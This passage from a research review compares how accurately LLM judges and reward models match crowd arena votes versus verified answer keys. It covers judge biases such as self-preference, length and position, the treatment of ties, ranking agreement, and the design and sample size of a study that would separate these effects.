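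On disputed political questions, even a sincere and well-informed vote can be a poor guide to what other people want. Jung and colleagues found 81 decided battles involving an answer that took a side instead of presenting several views. Those answers won 54% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. A different group of voters might have strongly favoured one kind of answer, which would have changed the ranking of the same models.

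## Does a judge that is accurate on verifiable tasks also predict arena votes?

Accuracy on verifiable tasks predicts agreement with arena voters only up to a point. Models that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones also predict votes poorly. But among competent judges, a large gain in accuracy on verifiable tasks comes with only a small gain on arena votes. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B is 23 percentage points more accurate than the older Gemma 3 27B on pairs with one right answer, but its agreement with arena voters is only 2 points higher. Noise in the votes explains part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

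### The same judges on votes and on answer keys

The dataset behind the longer-answer baseline, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests judges against both kinds of reference. Frick and colleagues built it mainly to evaluate reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers with a known preference, using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model:

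P(A is preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Developers then use the scores to train chatbots. A reward model can also act as a judge, by picking whichever answer it scores higher.

The first part of PPE is the 16,038 arena votes. For the second part, four small models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, each answered questions from the five verifiable benchmarks, 32 times per question. The researchers mostly kept questions that a model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. They drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer per question. Random guessing scores 50% on both parts.

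Frick and colleagues ran the LLM judges with two prompts, one from Arena-Hard-Auto and one from AlpacaEval. The last column is an average over the five benchmarks.

| Judge | Prompt | Votes matched | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B | (reward model) | 66.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.5% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
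| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
| Athene-RM-8B | (reward model) | 64.6% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 64.3% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AlpacaEval | 62.8% | 56% |

The two scores correlate at 0.79 across these eight rows, although three of the models appear twice. The prompt matters almost as much as the model. Switching Claude to the AlpacaEval prompt lowered its score by 9 points on the answer keys but by only 2 on the votes. The same switch lowered Llama's score on the answer keys and slightly raised it on the votes.

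The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Both LLM judges below used the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt.

| Judge | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 81% | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 71% | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 77% | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 62% | 55% | 62% | 74% |

Claude was the best judge of mathematics but close to guessing on code. On MBPP-Plus, always choosing the shorter answer would score 69%, higher than every judge in the study except OffsetBias, a small reward model trained on data meant to reduce bias. A judge's accuracy on verifiable tasks therefore depends on the task, and a developer who picked a judge by its MATH score would have no assurance that it could judge code, let alone predict votes.

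### Why 67% on votes and 68% on answer keys are different skills

An answer key is almost always right, so a perfect judge would score close to 100% on the correctness pairs. An arena vote is one user's choice, which may differ from what most users would choose. If a perfect judge on arena pairs is one that always picks the majority's choice, and a single vote matches that choice with probability v, the judge would agree with only a share v of the votes.

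Now take a judge that matches the majority view with probability q. The judge and the voter agree when both match the majority or both miss it. If their errors are independent,

agreement = qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

and solving for q gives

q = (agreement + v − 1) / (2v − 1)

If v is 80%, an observed agreement of 67% implies that q is (0.67 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60, or about 78%. The result depends heavily on v:

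| A single vote matches the majority (v) | Best possible score | Judge's implied accuracy (q) at 67% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 93% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 71% |

With v at 80%, a perfect judge would score 80% on votes, 30 points above guessing. Claude scores 67%, which is 17 points above guessing. On the answer keys, it scores 68%, which is 18 points above guessing out of a possible 50.

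Nobody has measured v, the rate at which a voter matches the majority, on the arena, because the public data have only one vote per battle. A value of 80% is plausible, because two people who each match the majority 80% of the time would agree with each other on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and experts agreed with users at that rate on Search Arena.

For a given v, the corrected figure is more likely to be too high than too low. If a confident tone misleads both the judge and the voter, they agree more often without the judge being any better. Judges also tend to do well on the pairs that voters find easy. Suppose v is 95% on half the pairs and 65% on the rest, for an average of 80%, and a judge always matches the majority on the easy half but guesses on the hard half. It will agree with 72.5% of the votes. The formula corrects this to 87.5%, but the judge matches the majority on only 75%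 of pairs.

The two answers in an arena battle come from different models, so a judge can do better than chance just by recognising the stronger model's style. This doesn't help on the correctness pairs, where one model wrote both answers.

### Two years of progress on answer keys

Judges' 2024 scores against answer keys are now out of date. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, because crowd preferences are a poor guide to correctness on such questions. Many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models scored 59% to 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best of 21 judges got 93.5% right.

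Agreement with voters has not risen in the same way. Cao and colleagues also tested these judges on both parts of PPE and on LMArena's 2025 votes. These are seven of them:

| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE answer keys | PPE votes | 2025 arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 80.9% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 78.6% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 65.4% |
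| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.9% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.5% | 53.4% | 53.6% | 51.6% |

Across all 21 judges, the correlation between the two PPE scores is 0.73. It falls to 0.57 without the three weakest judges, which were close to guessing on everything. Among the other 18, a judge that is 10 points better on the answer keys is on average only 1.5 points better on the votes. The 2025 votes give almost the same result. Each vote score is based on 1,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so small differences between judges mean little. The main contrast still holds, because Qwen3.6-27B chose the right answer 22 points more often than Gemma 3 27B on PPE but matched the votes no better.

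Noise lowers judges' scores and also shrinks the differences between them. If v is 80%, correcting for noise raises the gain on PPE votes from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 from 1.9 to 3.2 points, still far below the 22.8-point gain on the answer keys. However, if v were close to 70%, Gemma 3 would already have been near the best possible score, and Gemma 4 could hardly have improved on it.

Some evidence points against such a low ceiling. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its own votes and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 judges, without saying whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Either way, votes contain a predictable pattern that these judges miss, so noise alone can't explain their low agreement with voters.

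The judges seem to partly miss how much weight voters give to each quality. Cao and colleagues asked their judges which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of these comparisons, excluding two judges with severe position bias. Agreement on whether the final answer was correct was much lower, at 66% across all 21 judges. The researchers then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from the labels in each dataset.

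| Labels | Judge's own verdict | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| PPE answer keys | 66.6% | 74.5% |
| PPE votes | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| 2025 arena votes | 60.4% | 63.8% |

These are averages over the 21 judges on pairs not used to learn the weights. Judges can therefore predict votes slightly better with voters' priorities than with their own, but most of the disagreement remains. What remains may come from noise, from qualities that the 87 attributes miss, or from attributes whose importance changes with the prompt, since each dataset had only one set of weights.

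A stronger model can be worse at predicting votes. In Han and Kim's study, chance-corrected agreement with voters (where 1 is perfect) was 0.20 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.27 for the older, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. A lack of reasoning can't explain why Opus did worse, because it ran with low reasoning effort and Haiku ran with none.

### From single votes to a ranking

A judge that often disagrees with individual votes can still rank models correctly. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and model B on 45%. A judge that errs at random on 30% of prompts will pick A on 52% of all prompts (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3) and, with enough prompts, will rank the models correctly. A judge that errs on only 10% of prompts, but always against A, will pick A on 45% and rank the models wrongly, even with more prompts. Instance-level agreement depends only on how often the judge errs, while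 system-level agreement also depends on which models the errors favour.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings −1. The 20 models in PPE form 190 pairs, so each τ can be converted into a number of pairs in the wrong order:

| Judge and prompt | Votes matched | τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
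|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.7% | 0.86 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.3% | 0.88 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard-Auto | 65.7% | 0.91 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.72 | 27 |

Gemini matched fewer votes than GPT-4o but ranked the models slightly better. Claude with the AlpacaEval prompt matched almost as many votes as Gemini but put three times as many pairs of models in the wrong order.

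Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this on a larger scale, using eight reward models and ten LLMs, each LLM prompted in four ways, to score 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts. They then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts. The closest match had a τ of 0.83, meaning that about one pair of models in twelve was in the wrong order. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the largest LLMs. Judges that were more accurate on single pairs of answers from RewardBench did not always rank models better.

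Judges that ranked models better also tended to be more decisive, with a correlation of 0.55. For example, where voters preferred the stronger model 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. A judge with the voters' tastes but less noise would do this, though Gera and colleagues note that a judge might also rely on shortcuts to spot strong models.

The other trait, bias towards particular models, had a correlation of −0.56 with ranking quality. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first. Their median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, compared with 27th on the arena. Some of these differences may reflect different prompts, because the voters and the judges did not see the same answers.

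Han and Kim avoided this problem by using the same battles for both. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 2 of 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the larger Opus and Sonnet 5.5 each got 6 wrong. Even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair), Opus failed to reliably recover the voters' preference on eight of the 23 pairs with a clear winner among voters, and Sonnet failed on six. Checking one judge against another doesn't catch every error either, since Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one mistake on those 23 pairs, and it was on the same pair.

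A ranking can also be stable without being valid. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges rate answers on Arena-Hard-Auto for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The share of variation in the verdict that the five ratings didn't explain ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, and averaged about 55%. After the benchmark's usual conversion into Elo-style scores, almost all of this unexplained variation disappeared (R² = 0.998).

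Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty behind a neat ranking. Their results show that a judge may not follow its own marking scheme, but the unexplained share isn't necessarily random, because a judge might consistently reward something outside the five criteria. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a rating, which could add to the unexplained share. Averaging over hundreds of prompts smooths out random errors, which is useful if the judge is unbiased, but it also makes a biased judge look equally precise.

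High overall agreement can also come mostly from easy comparisons. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models were similar in performance. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that evaluators that compare every model with a single reference can rank models well only within certain ranges of ability, even when their overall correlation is high.

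Arena trained a reward model on its votes. For models released after the training data ended, the reward model's rankings correlated above 0.98 with those from live voting. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. Within 5 points, neither the reward model nor live votes could separate the models. These results are weak evidence about general-purpose LLM judges, which weren't trained on Arena's votes.

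### Which score predicts a better chatbot?

Frick and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict what happens when developers use a reward model for training. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, they paired the top-ranked answer to every prompt with a lower-ranked one. They then trained Llama separately on each of the nine sets of pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. Over six days in September 2024, arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting chatbots and three unmodified Llama models.

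| Reward model used in training | Average on answer keys | MATH | Chatbot's arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 79% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 73% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 68% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 71% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 70% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 70% | 1173 |
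| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 65% | 1172 |

The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so training with the last four reward models brought no measurable gain.

In this table, the average on the answer keys correlates at 0.60 with the chatbot's arena score, and MATH alone correlates at 0.75. With only nine chatbots, the usual 95% interval for the first figure runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on single arena votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the arena score, but they had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which makes a positive correlation less likely.

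How well a reward model ranked the 20 PPE models had almost no correlation with the result. This makes sense because, during training, a reward model only chooses among 16 answers from the same chatbot, so knowing which of two chatbots is usually better doesn't help it.

The vote-based measures had an advantage because arena votes also determined the outcome, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same collection of battles as the PPE votes. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled arena scores as the outcome instead, the vote-based measures predicted it slightly less well, while the answer-key measures did as well as before. The researchers suggest that accuracy on answer keys may be a better guide to quality apart from style. That is reasonable, but a slight change in a correlation across nine chatbots could easily be due to chance.

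## What must be held fixed for a fair comparison of the two settings?

A fair comparison keeps the prompts, answers, judges and judging instructions the same and changes only the reference (crowd votes or verified answers). Most existing comparisons change several of these at once. If a judge favours its own answers more on Arena than on MMLU, the cause could be the votes, answers closer in quality, different opponents or an older set of models.

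### What else changes between a benchmark and an arena

The prompts alone can change how biased a judge looks. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had the same five models answer the prompts in MT-Bench and in MindEval, a set of 50 simulated therapy sessions, and then judge the answers. Three different models came first on MT-Bench, depending on the judge, while four of the five judges produced the same ranking on MindEval.

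Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own MT-Bench answers the joint highest score, although the five judges together ranked it last. On MindEval, every judge, including Qwen itself, ranked it last. The MT-Bench result looks like self-preference, but Qwen may have been unable to tell the five models apart, because its average scores for them were within 0.15 points of each other on a ten-point scale. MindEval also has its own marking scheme and ten turns per session instead of MT-Bench's two, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

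The number of turns matters because Arena users can keep chatting before they vote, while most verifiable tasks end after one answer. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges against votes on coding conversations of at least two turns, but gave the judge all of the user's messages and only the last answer from each model. If a user voted because of an earlier answer, such as one with a mistake the judge never saw, the judge's disagreement could look like an error or a bias. Using only single-turn battles avoids this but leaves out the longer conversations.

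A judge's opponents affect both how often it deserves to win and how often it wrongly picks itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's harmful propensity on MATH500 depended heavily on the opponent. It also matters whether the two models in a battle are related, such as two sizes of the same model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that one score per model gives the wrong odds for Arena battles between related models. This hardly changes Arena's ranking, because most battles are between unrelated models. But in a regression that uses these scores to measure quality, the wrong odds could look like a judge's bias.

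The judging prompt must also be held fixed because it can affect the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines a verdict as the result of the question, the two answers, the prompt template and the judge's settings. In Frick and colleagues' tests, changing only the template lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy against answer keys much more than its agreement with votes. A study that asks for the "correct" answer in mathematics and the "better" answer in chat could therefore find a difference caused by its own wording.

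The judge models' age and ability can also create a difference. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows the instructions, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the small Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 12% to 15% for stronger MiniMax models. Many studies of arena votes use judges from 2023 and 2024, so comparing their results with those of 2026 judges on mathematics would partly measure how much models improved in between.

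### One bias on close and lopsided pairs

As with position bias, the same self-preference can look large or small depending on the quality gap between the answers. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing its own answer, whatever the task. If its answer is worse by g on the same scale, it picks that answer with probability σ(0.5 − g), compared with σ(−g) for an unbiased judge.

| Gap g | Picks own answer, no bias | Picks own answer, bias of 0.5 | Difference | Ratio |
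|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal answers) | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.1 points | 1.6 |

The judge looks eleven times as biased on equal answers as on the most lopsided pairs when bias is measured in percentage points, but more biased on the lopsided pairs when it is measured as a ratio. The differences that Roytburg and colleagues reported and the ratios that Pombal and colleagues reported can therefore move in opposite directions for the same judge. A control group doesn't solve this, because it measures the rate already shown in the "no bias" column.

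A judge that can solve a problem can easily distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, but two good answers from leading models on Arena may be almost equal. The judge would then look more biased on Arena when bias is measured in percentage points, even if its underlying bias were the same. The reverse can happen on very hard mathematics, where a judge that can't solve the problem can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

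On the log-odds scale, the bias is 0.5 in every row. Researchers could compare settings on that scale, using a regression that includes the gap, or compare only pairs with similar gaps. Some ways of selecting pairs make the problem worse. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on pairs that the judge originally got right, to separate bias from plain error. This probably also removes many of the close pairs, where a bias has the most effect.

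### How ties change the result

Studies with an answer key often keep only pairs in which exactly one answer is right, which excludes true ties. Arena voters see many pairs without a clear winner. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that 22% of 1,291 valid votes were "tie" or "both are bad" in an arena that ran for four days at a research conference and online.

Ties must be counted the same way in both settings. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with 100 equally good ones. It calls 80 pairs a tie, picks its own answer in 15 and picks the other in 5. Its answers win 75% of the time if the researchers drop the ties, but 55% if they count each tie as half a win. If one study drops ties on an arena and another counts them as half-wins on a benchmark, the two could report very different biases for the same behaviour.

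Researchers also disagree about how to treat a verdict that changes with the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues counted such pairs as ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random. But it also lets the judge state no preference, because both solutions to a checkable problem may be right or both may be wrong.

### What arena data can't show and edited answers can

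Arena data show how users voted on the answers they got, but not how the same users would have voted if one answer had been longer. Harder questions may attract longer answers, and stronger models may write more, so length can predict votes without causing them. For this reason, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* describes its estimates as associations, not causal effects.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that a judge's verdicts may contain no information at all about how much of a preference is bias. They use the model

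log-odds that the judge picks A = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (x_A − x_B) + κ

where A is the answer shown first, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers and κ is its bias towards the first position. When an elaborate answer beats a terse one, it may be better, or the judge may favour elaborate answers. If every answer has its own quality score and a fixed style, both explanations fit every possible comparison equally well.

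Across 48 sets of verdicts from four judges, Xu and colleagues found no information about c, even when they collected 26 times as many comparisons. They could estimate c only by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and giving both the same quality score. When a judge compares two such versions, quality cancels out, and only style and order are left to explain the verdict.

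Arena's style control avoids this problem because it gives each model one score for all its answers, which vary in length. Its length coefficient is still only an association.

One limit of using edited answers is that the result depends on what the researchers add. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it preferred the elaborate version in 100% of them, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. Both comparisons could be called tests of length bias, yet they give opposite results.

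Editing an answer to test a judge also shows only that the judge can be swayed, not how often this happens on ordinary answers. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, where people had labelled the better answer in each pair. On one group of pairs designed to mislead judges, it picked the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. On the ordinary pairs, it picked the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was better in 56%. The judge showed a clear length bias in one group and none in the other, although both had human labels.

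Controlled pairs can also confuse one bias with another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs that should end in a tie, so any preference counts as bias. In its style tests, the formatted answer always comes first. Unless the researchers also swap the order, a judge that favours the first position will appear to favour formatting.

To compare judges with voters, researchers would have to show both the same edits. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares two kinds of automated judge using one set of edits on the same prompts, a method that could also work for Arena voters. It cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as LLMs. For self-preference, a study needs control answers from other models instead, because rewriting an answer can change its quality.

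### When users want different things

Two users can send the same prompt and want different answers. If both ask how to cook rice, one may want only the ratio of water to rice and the other a full recipe. If 60% of users prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, no judge can match more than 60% of the votes on average, even though nobody voted by mistake. The correction for noisy votes would treat the minority's votes as errors. Calling a judge's preference for its own long answer harmful would also be misleading when 40% of users prefer that answer too.

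In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases in which more than one rating of the same answer is reasonable. If a person and an LLM judge both find the same two ratings acceptable but can each give only one, they may choose differently and seem to disagree even though they have the same view of the answer.

Guerdan and colleagues asked LLM judges for a single rating and, separately, for every rating they considered reasonable. They estimated that a judge that had rated a summary's fluency negatively had about a 10% to 53% chance of also accepting a positive rating, depending on the judge.

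Across 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, picking the judge that best matched people's single ratings led to results up to 31% worse than picking one by the full sets of ratings people would accept. The researchers had no full sets from people, so they simulated a range of possibilities. The tasks involved rating one text at a time for properties such as toxicity or relevance, so the size of the effect on arena votes is unknown.

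Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters a clearly defined tie option where possible. Arena has a tie button, but a tie can mean that the answers are equally good, that the user can't tell, or that each is better in a different way. Separate buttons for these cases would help show which disagreements with a judge are real.

People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or remain neutral. Annotators who chose "neutral" more often when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness (correlation 0.73), though only ten annotators did both tasks, so the exact correlation is uncertain. If the habit is personal, a benchmark's annotators and an arena's users could produce different tie rates on identical answers.

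He and colleagues then gave LLM judges a few of one annotator's earlier judgments and asked them to predict that person's next ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 points over a generic judge, and the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices helped most. Some of what looks like noise in the votes is therefore a predictable difference between people. A typical arena release has only one vote per battle, so we can't use it to measure how much of the apparent noise comes from such differences.

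### A study that would separate the causes

The study would take new prompts from an arena's users and sort them by whether they have a checkable answer. Checkable prompts could include mathematics problems with one definite result, coding tasks with unit tests, and instructions that a program can verify were followed. People would vote on the answers to both kinds of prompt, and the checkable prompts would also have an answer key.

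This allows two comparisons. On the checkable prompts, the researchers would measure each judge's bias once against the answer key and once against the votes. The prompts, answers and verdicts would be identical, so any difference would come from the reference. They would then compare the bias against votes on checkable prompts with the bias against votes on open-ended ones, which would change the kind of task while keeping the reference the same.

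At least a dozen judges from several companies would answer every prompt, and all of them would compete against the same models. They would use one judging prompt with a defined tie option and see each pair of answers in both orders. All conversations would have one turn, at least at first, so that judges and voters see the same text.

Each pair would need several voters. If each voter matches the majority view 80% of the time and voters err independently, the majority of five votes matches it 94% of the time. The split also roughly measures the quality gap, since a 5–0 vote suggests a larger gap than 3–2. The user who wrote the prompt should be one of the voters, because the others can only guess what it was for. If a prompt has an answer key, voters could see it after voting and say whether they would change their vote, which would separate mistakes from differences in taste.

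Each judge's losing answers would need controls drawn from other judges' answers that lost to the same opponent by a similar vote. The controls should also match the judge's answers in length and formatting.

### How many pairs would it take?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of votes needed to detect that one model beats another. A study needs about 2.63/δ² non-tied votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. If the better model's true win rate is 55%, that is about 1,050 votes.

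Comparing a judge's bias in two settings takes more, because both figures are uncertain. For the same chance of success, the standard formula is

pairs per setting ≈ 10.5 × (V₁ + V₂) / d²

where d is the difference to detect and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single result in each setting. For d = 0.05 and equal variances, it gives the following numbers for each judge.

| What the study measures | Variance | Pairs per setting |
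|---|---|---|
| How often the judge picks its own losing answer | 0.25 | 2,100 |
| The same rate minus the control's, from single verdicts | 0.50 | 4,200 |
| The same rate minus the control's, from probabilities | 0.05 | 420 |

The middle row assumes that the judge's verdicts on its own answer and on the control are unrelated. If they tend to agree, the number in that row falls. The variance in the last row comes from Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, where the differences had a standard deviation of about 22 points. That figure is based on only 20 questions, so 420 is an optimistic estimate.

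The 4,200 pairs are ones that the judge's own answer should lose. If its answers lose half the time, finding them requires 8,400 pairs per setting and, at five votes each, 42,000 votes. A dozen judges in two settings would need about a million votes, or about 100,000 if the lower variance holds. The judges can serve as one another's controls, so the control answers need no extra votes. Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard uses 9.2 million votes, so this would be a large undertaking but possible.

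Checkable prompts are harder to find. Jung and colleagues found that exactly one response was right on 23% of the mathematical prompts they could check. If the judge wrote the wrong response in half of these cases, collecting even 420 pairs in which the judge's own response lost would require about 3,700 checkable prompts, more than Jung and colleagues found among 135,634 battles. Researchers could instead collect several answers per prompt and select pairs with one right answer, as Frick and colleagues did, though pairs that share a prompt are not fully independent.

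Open-ended prompts may also produce more variable results. Lee compared votes on the same pairs of models and found that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between Arena prompts as between MT-Bench prompts. Part of this difference may be ordinary disagreement between voters, because Arena usually has only one vote per prompt.

More pairs can't make up for too few judges, because a single judge can noticeably change the average, as Gemma-2-9B did on AlpacaEval. A conclusion about LLM judges in general would have to account for variation between judges as well as the number of pairs.

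### Studies that come close

BigCodeArena lets users run the code before they vote. It shows both results only when both models have finished, so speed can't influence the vote. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes and tested judges on them with and without the results of running the code, such as screenshots. With the results, GPT-4o's agreement with voters rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, so some of its disagreement came from missing information rather than a difference in taste. However, InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

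The reference is still a vote, so a program that looks right on screen but fails on unusual input can win. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote answers on the site and served as judges, which would allow a test of self-preference. But the study guarantees only 700 votes per model. If a model lost half of them, that would leave about 350 pairs, far fewer than the 2,100 needed for even the simplest comparison.

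*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls correctness more strictly. It uses 1,200 answers to questions about medical images, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model on each dataset. Six judges assessed every answer without being told which model wrote it. On average, they favored their own answers more when those answers were wrong. The judges saw one answer at a time, with no opposing answer, and the reference was an answer key rather than votes.

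*WebCraftBench* (2026) has both test-based scores and human votes for the same pairs of web applications. The two agreed on 168 of 197 pairs (85%) from a private copy of Arena's coding site, and most of the disagreements were on pairs with similar scores. Six annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes, so agreement with ordinary crowd votes might be lower. Running LLM judges on a few thousand such pairs, with both the original and corrected votes kept, would provide the checkable half of the proposed study.
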